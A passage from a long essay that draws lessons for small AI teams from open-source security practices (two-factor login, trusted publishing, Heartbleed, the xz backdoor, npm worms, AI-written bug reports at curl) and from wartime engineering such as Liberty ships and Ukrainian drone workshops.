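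When PyPI announced in 2022 that it would apply the rule first to the top 1% of projects, some developers moved their code elsewhere. Others objected that companies were getting the benefit while volunteers did the work. PyPI (2023) replied that individuals are more exposed than companies, since a company can hire people to check its dependencies and clean up after an attack. That is a fair point about who benefits, but volunteers still do the extra work unpaid.

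Outside money covered some of the cost. Google sponsored 4,000 hardware keys for maintainers of the most downloaded projects (Fiedler, 2024, *2FA Required for PyPI*). Amazon Web Services and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, funded PyPI's safety engineer and its malware-reporting project. GitHub paid for its own programme. It redesigned the enrolment steps beforehand, and its support requests about two-factor login fell by a third. PyPI still had to resolve 2,221 account recovery requests in 2025, so the practice requires ongoing work even after everyone has enrolled.

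It is much less clear how many attacks the rule prevented. PyPI and GitHub describe large security gains, but they report enrolment rather than the number of accounts stolen before and after the rule. It must have stopped some thefts, because a stolen password is no longer enough to log in. In 2025, however, attackers set up a fake PyPI login page that passed the victim's password and one-time code to the real site. Hardware keys and passkeys resist this trick because they check the site's address. PyPI (2025) reported that more than 52% of active users had a phishing-resistant method. Login checks don't help when the account holder is the attacker, as in the xz backdoor.

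### Publishing without a stored password

Two-factor login doesn't cover automated releases. Many projects use a build service to assemble and upload each release, and the service can't confirm a login by phone. Maintainers therefore gave it a token, a long password that works without that confirmation. Anyone who copied the token could publish as the project until somebody revoked it.

Trusted publishing closes much of this gap. The maintainer tells the registry once which repository and automated process may publish the package. For each release, the build service proves its identity to the registry and receives a temporary credential, so there is no permanent token to steal. A thief who takes over the repository can still publish. PyPI pioneered the method in April 2023 and npm added it in July 2025, according to Petri's *GitHub Announces New Security Updates to Block NPM Supply Chain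 Attacks*.

By the end of 2025, more than 50,000 PyPI projects used the method, accounting for over 20% of the year's uploads. The share of projects using it is probably lower, because active projects upload more often. This uptake is still respectable for a voluntary practice under three years old. I guess it did comparatively well because it spares maintainers a chore.

GitHub also meant to let adoption "grow organically" on npm, according to a statement quoted by SecurityWeek. After a series of attacks, including a worm that spread from package to package, it began restricting the alternative, publishing with tokens. From November 2025, new tokens that could publish required two-factor login by default and expired within 90 days, according to GitHub's *npm security update* (2025). Maintainers with automated releases could still opt out of the second factor. GitHub revoked all the old permanent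 tokens on 9 December, as its *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025) announced.

The option to skip the second factor then became the weak point. Since 31 July 2026, tokens that skip it can no longer add maintainers or create new tokens, according to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026). In January 2027 they are due to lose the ability to publish directly, and a person will have to approve each package they submit, according to The Hacker News' *npm 12 disables install scripts* (2026). GitHub needed more than a year to close an exception it had created to let people keep working. Anyone setting a default for AI agents should expect similar demands for exceptions, especially from developers who automate the most.

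### Signing and fuzz testing

A signature lets a user check who produced a file and whether anyone has altered it since. Signing by hand is tedious, and the old GitHub checks can't show how many developers did it. PyPI's newer version is the attestation, a signed statement of where a file came from. According to Sigstore, a project that provides signing tools, developers who combine trusted publishing with the standard GitHub publishing tool produce attestations by default.

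In 2025, 17% of uploads to PyPI included an attestation. Just over 20% of uploads came through trusted publishing, so most developers who had adopted that method seem to have started signing as well, many perhaps without noticing. PyPI has never required attestations, so researchers can't compare security before and after a requirement. The upload figure also doesn't show how many users check attestations. A valid attestation proves only where the code came from, so even terrible code can have one.

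Fuzz testing is better suited to finding accidental faults. Maintainers write small programs that pass random input to their code, and Google's free OSS-Fuzz service generates the input and reports crashes. By July 2022 the service covered 650 open-source projects, including 50 npm packages and 104 PyPI packages. Scorecard missed projects that used other fuzzing tools, and about 18% of its results were inconclusive, so the true number using fuzzing is higher by an unknown amount. Zahan and colleagues note that fuzzing is tricky and takes expertise in JavaScript, which may be why so few npm projects used the free service. Nobody has required fuzzing for packages on either registry, and enrolment figures don't measure how much harm it prevented.

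| Practice | Who paid | Who benefited | What a tool did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login | Grants and sponsors for PyPI; GitHub for GitHub and npm; maintainers in time | People who install packages, and maintainers whose accounts stay safe | The registry blocked uploads, but people still had to enrol and log in |
| Trusted publishing | Registries built it; maintainers set it up once | Maintainers, who manage fewer tokens, and people who install packages | The build service obtained a new credential for each release |
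| PyPI attestations | Google's open-source security team, working with the security firm Trail of Bits | Users who check them | The standard publishing tool signed by default |
| Fuzz testing with OSS-Fuzz | Google for the computing; projects for the test programs | Projects and their users | The service generated input and reported crashes |

Decentralized projects adopted these practices with help. In all four cases, an organization with money or staff built the tool, and volunteers did a smaller part of the work.

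### How far the record applies to models

Practices that protect a file on its way to the user should transfer to AI with little change. A model, like a package, is a file in a registry, and anyone who steals the publisher's password can replace it just as easily. If the person who quantized the pharmacy team's model had signed the copy, the programmer could check that it came from that person, but she still wouldn't know whether the model's safeguards worked after quantization.

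Code is much easier to inspect for faults than a model. If the pharmacy agent orders 400 boxes when it should order 40, the programmer can look for the line that caused the error, change it and test the result. If the model occasionally gives dangerous advice about dosage, she has no equivalent line to fix among its billions of parameters. She can only try many questions and hope that they resemble the ones customers will ask. Retraining the model may correct the advice but also change other behaviour, so she has to repeat her old tests. Agent skills are more like packages, because a person can read the instructions, but a model follows instructions less predictably than a computer runs code.

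Counting known failures would be at least as misleading for models as it was for the 2,422 packages, because the model with the most reported failures may be the one the most people have tested.

The largest difference between open-source packages and AI models is in recalling a harmful release. PyPI handled 92% of malware reports within 24 hours in 2025, and it can remove a package or stop people from installing it. Neither PyPI nor a model registry can delete copies that people have already downloaded. But most people who run a vulnerable package want the repaired version, even if they take three years to install it. Someone who downloaded a model because it helps with attacks has good reason to keep the old copy and ignore the update. For that kind of harm, developers have to test before release, because only the users who want a later patch will install it.

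## When does volunteer code review fail?

The programmer Eric Raymond gave the best-known argument for open-source review in his essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997): "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He argued that when anyone can read the code, somebody will quickly spot each fault and somebody, perhaps a different person, will see how to fix it. If he is right, a popular project doesn't need a boss to order reviews, because its users will review the code anyway.

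The arithmetic supports Raymond's claim as long as people actually read the code. If each reader independently has a 5% chance of spotting a fault, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 40% with ten readers and 99% with a hundred. But someone who installs a program without reading it has no chance of spotting the fault. Most users never read the code, so the number of users is a poor guide to the number of reviewers.

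The number of contributors isn't a good guide either. Meneely and Williams tested Raymond's claim on the Linux kernel in *Secure Open Source Collaboration* (2009), and found that files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to have a vulnerability as files changed by fewer. This suggests that having many authors doesn't replace review. It doesn't refute Raymond, because frequently changed files tend to be large and complicated, and changing a file is not the same as reviewing it.

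### Heartbleed: too few reviewers

OpenSSL is a library that encrypts traffic for a large share of the world's websites. In 2011 Robin Seggelmann, a doctoral student in Germany, wrote a feature that lets two computers check that their connection is still open. The code used a message length supplied by the other computer without checking it. A request that overstated this length could therefore make a server send back private data from its memory, possibly including passwords and encryption keys.

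OpenSSL reviewed changes before accepting them. Stephen Henson, one of its core developers, examined the change, missed the same omission and accepted it on New Year's Eve. The feature reached users in March 2012, and the flaw remained for two years. At the time, the project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Thousands of companies relied on the code and could have paid someone to read it, but each could assume that another company had.

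In spring 2014 Neel Mehta of Google's security team found the flaw, and engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security firm, found it independently within days while improving a testing tool. The maintainers published a fix on 7 April. This supports part of Raymond's claim, since skilled people found the flaw soon after they looked in the right place. But they were paid specialists, and they didn't look there until two years after the flaw appeared.

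Within weeks of the publicity about Heartbleed, large technology companies set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a fund that paid for full-time OpenSSL developers. OpenSSL enlarged its team and required another team member to review each change. Google launched its OSS-Fuzz testing service in 2016, partly because of Heartbleed. The extra staff and testing probably mattered more than the new review rule, because a reviewer had read and approved the change that caused Heartbleed.

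### The xz backdoor: a trusted newcomer

Nearly every Linux system includes xz, a set of compression tools. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years without pay, largely alone. In late 2021 a newcomer using the name Jia Tan began sending useful changes. The next year several accounts complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was an "unpaid hobby project." The accounts that complained seem to have done little else, so security researchers suspect that they belonged to the same operation as Jia Tan's.

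Collin gradually gave Jia Tan the right to accept changes and publish releases. This was reasonable given what he knew, because he was exhausted and Jia Tan was capable and had a long record of good work. In February 2024 Jia Tan published a release with a backdoor, a hidden way to take control of computers that accept remote logins. Jia Tan disguised most of the malicious code as test data. The part that activated it was in the release archive but not in the public repository, so even a careful reader of the repository would have missed it.

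The xz project had signed releases, automated fuzz testing and a maintainer who approved changes. But by the time the backdoor was released, Jia Tan was approving changes and signing releases, and had persuaded the OSS-Fuzz service to change its settings for xz in a way that probably made the backdoor less likely to be discovered. Review catches contributors' mistakes and some malicious changes, but it can't stop a malicious reviewer when nobody else is there to object.

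Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor while measuring a database's speed on a test version of Linux. He noticed that logins took about half a second longer than they should and used too much processor time. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the backdoored release and before the main stable versions of Linux had adopted it.

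Defenders of open source count Andres Freund's discovery of the xz Utils backdoor as a success, because he could trace a slow login into someone else's code, while a user of a closed product could only have reported it. Critics reply that a faster backdoor would have gone unnoticed. Both are right, but other projects can't rely on a backdoor being slow enough to notice.

Linux distributors withdrew the release. Collin removed Jia Tan's access and published a clean version in May. Two open-source foundations warned maintainers about similar takeover attempts. The warning may help maintainers recognize such pressure, but it doesn't provide paid help for those who are exhausted.

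### The npm worms: stolen publishing rights

Anyone with publishing rights to an npm package can release a new version without review, and other people's projects may install it automatically within hours. In September 2025 attackers used this to spread a self-copying worm called Shai-Hulud. Trend Micro, a security company, traced the attack to a phishing email that posed as an npm security alert. The worm searched infected computers for credentials, logged in to npm as the developer and added itself to their other packages, according to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. It reached more than 500 packages.

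The defenses against the attack were two-factor login and malware scanning. Two-factor login covered important packages, but not every token used for automatic publishing. GitHub says that more than 30,000 packages are published each day, that hundreds of them contain malicious code, and that a person confirms each detection before the company acts. If the scanner blocked every suspicious package automatically, a false alarm on even 1% of packages would disrupt about 300 legitimate releases a day.

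TAG Security's *Shai-Hulud Self-Replicating Worm* credits the discovery to Socket, a company that monitors packages. The registry removed the infected versions, and GitHub began tightening its rules on tokens. CISA advised organizations to replace all developers' credentials and go back to package versions from before the attack.

A second wave in November 2025 reached almost 500 packages, according to *New wave of widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025) from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre. A worm called ChainDrop followed in August 2026. Attackers took over the GitHub account of one maintainer, whose best-known package had around 127 million weekly downloads, and pushed malicious files directly to the main branch. Muncaster (2026) reports in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* that the attackers then published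 immediately through the project's normal release process, so the infected versions carried valid signed statements of origin. The statements correctly identified the repository the files came from, but nobody had reviewed the files.

Muncaster put the damage at over 430 packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, published the same day, gave three times as many. Either way, the attack had moved from the token to the account behind it. A rule requiring a second person's approval might have stopped the push, provided that the stolen account couldn't switch the rule off. In September 2026 the security firm Aikido found worm code that researchers had already documented in four new npm releases, which had got past the registry's scanning, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*

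GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) announced staged publishing, which holds a new version until a package owner approves it with a second login factor. This should slow a worm that relies on publishing hundreds of packages unattended. In a project with one maintainer, however, the maintainer approves their own work, so the delay protects against account theft more than against mistakes.

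### AI-written reports and the curl project

In all three cases too few people examined the code. AI can supply many more readers, and curl, which transfers data over the internet and has perhaps 30 billion installations, has had more experience of this than most projects. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, works on it full time, funded by support customers, and other experienced maintainers help him handle reports of security flaws. Every report also needs review, because someone has to test the claim, judge its importance and usually write the fix.

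From April 2019, curl paid people who found vulnerabilities. The programme produced 87 confirmed flaws for a little over $100,000. Then language models made it easy to write convincing reports of flaws that didn't exist. The share of reports that described real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% in earlier years to under 5% in 2025. According to LWN, a Linux news site, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, first asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports, reporters stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. He also tried public shaming, which helped a little.

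The curl project stopped paying rewards for reports on 31 January 2026. This was sensible, since reporters could profit from a lucky guess while the maintainers had to do the work of checking it. The project also moved its reports from HackerOne, a reporting platform, to GitHub, but found GitHub's tools inadequate and moved back on 1 March without restoring the payments. The flood of reports did subside at first, but the change of platform may have contributed, so the drop isn't clear evidence that ending the rewards worked. Curl was also unusual, since HackerOne's figures showed no comparable rise in reports at other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Node.

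The reports soon resumed, and this time most were accurate. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that by late May curl was getting more than one a day, twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. In October, his *ignore the slop* (2026) rejected the advice to disregard AI-generated reports, because invented ones had practically disappeared since the spring and ignoring real flaws would leave curl's users exposed. All of the hundreds of reports from the preceding months had involved AI to some extent.

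Better reports meant more work for the team. In the slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg wrote that each report takes hours to days and that reports rarely include a fix. The team had seven members in September 2025, when it was receiving three or four reports a week (Stenberg, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, 2025). During one stretch in October 2026, about ten arrived each day (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, 24 October 2026). If each took only four hours of one person's time, ten a day would keep five people busy full time.

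This load also led curl to change other practices. The maintainers had always handled suspected vulnerabilities in private until a fix was ready. Since 26 October they have handled those of low and medium severity in public, hoping that outsiders will share the work. Stenberg, in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), admits that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them. The project is also adopting a stricter definition of a vulnerability. It now limits each contributor to two open pull requests (proposed changes) at a time, because AI-assisted changes had multiplied and some contributors didn't seem to understand the ones they submitted.

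This looks a little like the drift Vaughan described at NASA, where tolerance for small problems grew step by step. But curl's maintainers chose the new threshold openly and justified it by saying that many reported flaws depend on combinations of options nobody would use. Outsiders can therefore argue with each decision. It is not yet clear whether they will do enough of the checking to make up for the lost privacy.

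The effort has made curl safer in at least one respect. The October release fixed 24 vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 16 October 2026. One was curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023, and Stenberg explained in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) that it had led the team to bring the release forward by a few weeks. So Raymond was half right about curl. AI has made bugs easy to find, but someone still has to decide which ones matter and repair them.

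In September 2026 Simson Garfinkel, Josiah Dykstra and four co-authors gave a similar warning about open source in general, in a piece for a policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computing professionals. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) summarizes their argument that AI tools write code and find flaws quickly, while the people who must judge the results often have no reliable income for doing so. Garfinkel and his co-authors compare the Linux Foundation's $292 million of revenue in 2024 with the $2.4 million of the Apache Software Foundation, many of whose projects depend on volunteers. They accept that AI contributions may improve, but expect the volume to remain a problem. Curl's experience supports their argument, but it is one project, and figures for open source as a whole are hard to collect because each project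 governs itself.

Funding still tends to come after a disaster. Stenberg admitted he was jealous of projects that had shipped a horrible bug and then got money to hire engineers, which is roughly what happened to OpenSSL.

### A firm that doubled its output

A company can pay its reviewers and tell them what to read, so it should cope better than a volunteer project. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer. Ten months later that number had roughly doubled.

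| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that received an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |

The company's pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes with written comments from reviewers fell from 39% to 21%, but because the total was three times as large, the number with comments still rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. Most of the extra changes got a silent approval or only an automated review. This fits the prediction that human review suffers when changes multiply faster than reviewers.

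Reversions, pull requests that undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of the total than before. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. He et al. reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Either the automated reviewers caught many of the faults that people no longer looked for, or much of the earlier human review had caught few faults.

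Reversions are a weak measure of safety, however. Reversions per developer rose 1.4-fold, but their share fell because all pull requests rose 1.8-fold. He and colleagues did not trace each change to see whether someone later undid it. Developers also often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one, and they can only undo a fault they have noticed. Heartbleed went unnoticed for two years, so the change that introduced it would have counted as a success during that time. A count of reversions also gives a misplaced button the same weight as a leak of customers' passwords.

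Volunteer projects also lack several advantages this firm had. The company could assign reviewers and buy AI tools without a spending limit. Reviewers knew whom to ask about a change because the people sending changes were colleagues, and a manager could deal with anyone who was careless. Because the firm provided online software, it could probably correct many faults on its own servers, whereas an open-source maintainer has to wait for users to update. However, volunteers can refuse changes more easily than employees whose boss has set a target, as curl did with its limit of two. He et al. describe the company as a nearly ideal setting for AI and its gains as an upper bound. If human review declined even there, a project run in people's spare time is unlikely to do better without limiting what it accepts.

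### AI tools that work for the maintainers

An outside reporter can leave the hard work of fixing a bug to the maintainers, so it matters whether the people running an AI tool also help with repairs. Engineers at Aisle, a security company, spent about a year examining curl with their own AI tools. Their work led to 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or individual has found in curl, and Aisle's staff wrote several dozen changes to the code. Stenberg's *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026) has only praise for the arrangement, including both the findings and the skilled people behind the tools.

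A more automated service gave mixed results. After the AI company Anthropic reported the high-severity flaw, curl joined the company's free scanning programme for important open-source projects. On 5 November 2026, the maintainers received one email listing 45 reported vulnerabilities. Stenberg gives the team's verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026).

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
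| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner was right that something needed fixing in 41 of the 45 cases (91%), and right about a vulnerability in 11%. Some of its suggested patches were almost exactly what the project needed, but more often a person had to write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open two weeks later. Stenberg found the reports far too long and may reconsider taking part if the findings remain so trivial. That decision would be harder because the same company's AI had already found curl's most serious flaw in three years, and a maintainer can't know in advance which batch of reports will contain another.

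The one completely wrong finding shows the risk of accepting AI repairs unread. It had the problem backwards, and its proposed change would have created the vulnerability it reported. By Google's count, its CodeMender, an AI agent that writes security patches, contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025. The total shows that such tools can produce acceptable repairs in real projects, but it doesn't include the hours maintainers spent checking them, which an unpaid team would most want to know.

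A small AI project may gain more from these tools than curl does. Curl already had experienced reviewers and years of testing, whereas the pharmacy team's only programmer has nobody to read her changes. Even an automated reviewer that catches half of her mistakes is a large improvement, as long as she has time to deal with what it finds. An AI model that reviews its own code may miss the same faults twice, so a different model would be a better reviewer. No reviewer can find faults in the fine-tuned model itself by reading, so the team has to notice when the model behaves oddly and keep investigating, as Freund did with xz.

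## What happened to testing and review in wartime engineering?

When curl's maintainers could no longer keep up, they limited how many changes each person could submit. Engineers in a war have less freedom to turn work away, because people can also die when a ship or aircraft arrives late. If the adoption inequality holds, these engineers will drop slow checks and keep quick ones. American shipbuilders and airmen faced that pressure under a central authority in the Second World War. Ukraine's drone makers, who have faced it since 2022, are spread across hundreds of separate firms and workshops, so they are a closer parallel to the pharmacy team.

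### Cracks in the Liberty ships

The United States had to build merchant ships faster than German submarines could sink them. Its yards built 71 between 1930 and 1937 and 5,777 between 1939 and 1945, according to UNC Charlotte's *Liberty Ship Fatigue Failures*, a teaching case for engineers. Many were Liberty ships, freighters that different yards built to one standard design. Sassda (2023), a stainless steel trade association, counts 37 yards in the programme, 18 of them new. The yards gained much of their speed by welding steel plates instead of riveting them, and one yard finished a ship in five days.

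On the night of 16 January 1943, the Schenectady, a new tanker, cracked in half at its dock in Portland, Oregon. The water was still and the air was about −5°C. In March its sister ship, the Esso Manhattan, broke in two at the entrance to New York harbour. Crews and yards had reported fractures in earlier ships, but TWI, a welding institute, calls the Schenectady the first catastrophic failure. People may have come to accept the earlier cracks as normal, a pattern known as the normalization of deviance, since the Coast Guard asked for a general investigation only after whole ships had broken.

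The hulls cracked for several reasons at once. Steel that stretches in warm weather can snap in the cold, and engineers knew little about this when the programme began. The square corners of the cargo hatches concentrated the strain on the deck at a few points. In a riveted hull, a crack often stops at the edge of a plate because the next plate is separate. Welding made the hull continuous, so a crack that started at a hatch corner could run through the deck and down both sides.

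The board of investigation began work in April 1943 and coordinated research while shipyards kept building. The National Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory, tested steel from fractured ships, and the Ship Structure Committee circulated the results. The board's conclusions appeared in the Navy Department's *Final report of board of investigation* (1947).

Counts of damaged ships vary enormously with the definition of damage. About 970 of some 5,000 ships (one in five) had reported structural failures by April 1946, according to Sinclair's (2008) summary of Peter Elphick's book *Liberty* in *US built merchant ship structural failures*. UNC Charlotte gives 127 ships out of 4,694 (one in 37) with a Class I fracture, the most serious category. Docs Populi's *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser's WWII ship quality* emphasizes the 25 ships that fractured completely, one in 188 of those 4,694,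 and calls the overall record impressively safe. The last figure is the most favorable to the yards, but the small cracks were also useful because they gave investigators far more cases to study than the 25 wrecks.

The board also examined the causes of 2,504 fractures. It blamed faulty workmanship alone for 25% of them and a combination of poor workmanship and inadequate design for another 20%. In the remaining 55%, the design was so poor that perfect workmanship would have done little to help. Enough inspectors to catch every bad weld could therefore have prevented at most about 45% of the fractures.

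Because the yards shared a design, corrections to it could also be used across yards. Designers rounded off the hatch corners in the Liberty plans. Yards improved their welding practice and fitted both new ships and ships already in service with barriers to stop cracks from spreading, including bars along the edge of the deck. The American Bureau of Shipping, which sets technical rules for merchant ships, did not begin to specify the composition of steel for thicker hull plates until after the war.

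No ship with the anti-fracture devices failed, according to UNC Charlotte. The strength of that evidence depends on how many ships had them. If fitted ships had still faced the average 2.7% risk of a Class I fracture, a group of 100 would have had about a 6% chance of having no such fractures, and a group of 200 less than 1%. Ships that received the devices late in the war also had fewer winters in which to break. Still, in a letter published with Williams and Meyerson's *Investigation of Fracture in the Tanker Capitan*, the chairman of the Ship Structure Committee wrote that later accidents had given no reason to amend the board's conclusions.

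The corrections reached the whole fleet because the government controlled it. The Maritime Commission, the federal agency that ordered the ships, could change the plans for every yard and bring finished ships back for alteration. A lab that releases an open-weight model cannot change or recall the copies people have downloaded.

### Checklists and flying safety

The pilot's checklist dates from before the war. In October 1935 a prototype of the B-17 bomber crashed on take-off at an Army airfield in Ohio, killing two of the men aboard. The crew had forgotten to release a lock that holds the control surfaces still when the aircraft is parked. The pilots were experienced, so more training was unlikely to solve the problem. Army airmen instead wrote short lists of steps for each stage of a flight, so that crews would not have to rely on memory.

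A checklist requires about as little effort as a safety practice can. It takes a minute or two, and a pilot who skips it is among the first to suffer, so both c and q in the inequality favour using it.

Checklists alone did not make wartime flying safe. Tillman (2011) gives wartime rates of 30 accidents per 100,000 flight hours for the B-17 and 245 for the P-39, a fighter. From 1980 to 2000, the US Air Force's rate of major accidents was below 2 per 100,000 flight hours.

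The Army Air Forces expanded extremely quickly. Training officers had worried since 1938 that quality would suffer, according to *The Foundations of a War Training Program*, a chapter of the service's official history. When the expansion began in 1939, each combat group trained its own crews to fight as a team, and *Combat Crew and Unit Training*, another chapter, reports that there was no other provision for this training. This fairly decentralized arrangement depended on every group having enough experienced people.

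Accidents in the continental United States killed about 15,000 people during the war, or roughly eleven a day. RealClearHistory's *Sobering Stats* (2019) describes these as training deaths, while Aircrew Remembered gives a similar death toll for accidents of all kinds in the country, which numbered more than 54,000. Flying accidents worldwide killed more than 26,000 of the service's members, one of its safety officers said in a speech reported in the newspaper article *Aviation Accident Rate* (November 1945).

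Those totals are terrible, but they don't show whether flying became more dangerous, because the number of flights had also grown enormously. Time's *Death in Training* reported that deaths among Army student pilots had risen from 13 per 1,000 before the war to 20. Time's *Glad to be Wrong* found that accidents per hour flown were slightly lower in the first eight months of 1942 than in the 1930s, while the fatality rate was slightly higher. Both could be right, because the first counted deaths per student and the second covered all Army flying by the hour. The student figures came from the government's wartime information office, which had some interest in reassuring the public.

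The Army Air Forces took control of training and safety away from individual units. In February 1942 it put the training of individual airmen under a single command, according to *Individual Training of Flying Personnel*. From March 1942 a central office collected statistics through standard reports, which began at each base and moved up to headquarters. The Army Air Forces (1945) later compiled a digest from these reports, with a section on flying safety. The Office of Flying Safety issued reference files for bombardiers and flight surgeons, and standard manuals for individual types of aircraft, several of which are listed on The Online Books Page. The service also introduced and enforced stricter safety rules during the war.

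*Glad to be Wrong* credited the good accident figures of 1942 to close command and thorough safety education. That is plausible, but aircraft, instructors and students were all changing at once, so the effect of a manual or a reporting form can't be isolated from accident rates alone. The central records did show that one type of aircraft crashed far more often than another, which a single base would have struggled to establish.

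A central authority can also set its own standards aside. Tillman writes that the first B-29 crews were supposed to have 400 hours' experience in multi-engine aircraft, but the service could not find enough pilots with that experience and needed the bomber too urgently to wait. The B-29 had 40 accidents per 100,000 hours, a worse rate than the older B-17's. Commanders may have been right to accept that risk, and they at least had a written standard that let them judge how far they were departing from it.

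### Ukraine's drone workshops

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, the Ukrainian army could not officially buy small FPV drones, because its catalogue had no name for them. They are called FPV, or first-person view, because the pilot wears goggles that show live video from the drone. These drones were among the weapons soldiers most wanted, so volunteers raised money from the public to buy them. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, describes this period in *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*. The report, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, draws on more than 50 interviews from 2024 and 2025.

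Many volunteers built drones in improvised home workshops, and companies followed. *Game of drones*, from the Polish research institute OSW, counts 41 new firms in the aircraft industry in 2022, 132 in 2023 and 183 in 2024, with nearly all of the growth coming from drones. According to Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower*, more than 500 companies made drones by 2026, and 40 to 50 of them led the market. Annual production of FPV drones rose from a few thousand in 2022 to about 3 million in 2025.

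The scattered workshops had advantages. A Russian air strike on one of them could not stop production, and a workshop could adapt its drones to the unit it supplied. But OSW also reports wide differences in quality, assembly methods and operating procedures. By 2025 Ukraine's drone forces were using more than 250 models, so a soldier who moved to another unit might have to learn new equipment, and a repair that worked on one model might be useless on another.

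Drone makers relied on reports from the front instead of long trials. Engineers worked alongside combat units, received data on how their drones performed and sent back modified versions within weeks. Just Security describes this as a form of quality control under real conditions and contrasts it with European defence certification, which can take years.

It also reports that some brigades rework up to half of the drones they receive before using them. The brigades are skilled reviewers who catch faults and adapt drones to the latest Russian jamming, which a factory could not have predicted. But they are also doing work that the makers did not do, at a place and time where their hours are very valuable. A brigade that receives 1,000 drones and spends an hour reworking each of 500 loses the equivalent of more than twelve 40-hour weeks. AI developers who ship early and let users find the faults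 shift the same kind of work onto people who are usually less able to make repairs.

### How state approval changed

Ukraine's government deliberately removed steps from the old approval process, including some oversight. Before the invasion, a new weapon took about 11 years on average to reach the army. By 2025 the average was 18 months, and as little as six months for small expendable systems. Under the old process, repeated ministry inspections had slowed projects down, while some officials and factory managers had colluded to keep funding weapons that never arrived. Removing those inspections probably reduced safety only slightly.

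The ministry still evaluates products, but only after companies have designed and tested prototypes with their own money. If it approves a working product, it adds it to a list from which almost 700 military units can buy directly. Soldiers with combat experience sit on the evaluation commissions and have a decisive say. A government test range called Iron Range takes applications online, and a company can get approval for limited operational use within weeks.

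This is independent review, and the soldiers have a strong personal interest in doing it properly. Unlike in open-source review, a company has a good reason to submit its work, because the state buys on an enormous scale.

Approval became stricter in December 2024, when new regulations required suppliers to certify that their products met technical standards and to obtain an expert assessment of each model. OSW reports that the rules addressed the excessive variety of models but slowed purchasing and created new opportunities for corruption, because an official could now hold up a sale by withholding a document. Slow approval was also dangerous because units needed to replace lost drones quickly.

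In June 2025 the Defence Ministry launched DOT-Chain Defence, an online marketplace where selected brigades could order drones from approved suppliers, leave reviews and request maintenance. CSIS reports that more than 80 makers applied, proposing over 400 models. By October only about a dozen had been approved, according to OSW. The marketplace therefore combined quick buying with fairly strict screening of suppliers.

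| Change | What it improved | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Separate drone budget and simpler purchasing rules, 2023 | Units could get commercial drones quickly | Designs and quality continued to vary |
| Certification and expert assessment, December 2024 | Suppliers had to meet defined technical standards | Slower deliveries and a risk of corruption |
| DOT-Chain Defence, June 2025 | Brigades could choose, order and review approved drones | Few suppliers had access at first |

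The military also pushed for shared standards. It required reconnaissance drones to send their data to common digital systems and began to classify AI modules as separate products in line with NATO standards. These modules are small computers with software that makers can fit to different drones. Compatibility was still a problem in March 2026, when KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) recommended that developers prioritize modules that work across different hardware, along with shared data and testing environments.

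Training also became more uniform. Companies produced instructions and videos, and drone schools added automated functions to their courses. A soldier can now learn those functions in half an hour to a day. The course is short because software does more of the flying, so it is not good evidence that new operators understand how the software might fail.

Grey Dynamics' *Ukraine's Drone Economy* describes the industry as alternating between decentralized agility and central correction. That fits the sequence of rules better than steady progress towards either freedom or control. It also supports the earlier prediction about gatekeepers. The ministry could refuse firms sales, so it did not have to command all 500 of them. But its power was limited, because volunteers still supplied drones and local governments gave military units 16 billion hryvnias in 2023.

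An AI registry might copy parts of this system, such as quick tests by experienced users and reviews from verified buyers, but it would have much less to offer developers in return. Most small developers give their models away, so losing a place in a catalogue would hurt them far less than losing a military contract would hurt a supplier.

### Tests of AI guidance

Some of the drones now use AI to recognize objects, navigate without satellite signals or complete the last part of a flight when jamming cuts the radio link. Bondar examined these systems in CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025). Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with these features in 2024, about 0.5% of the roughly 2 million it produced that year.

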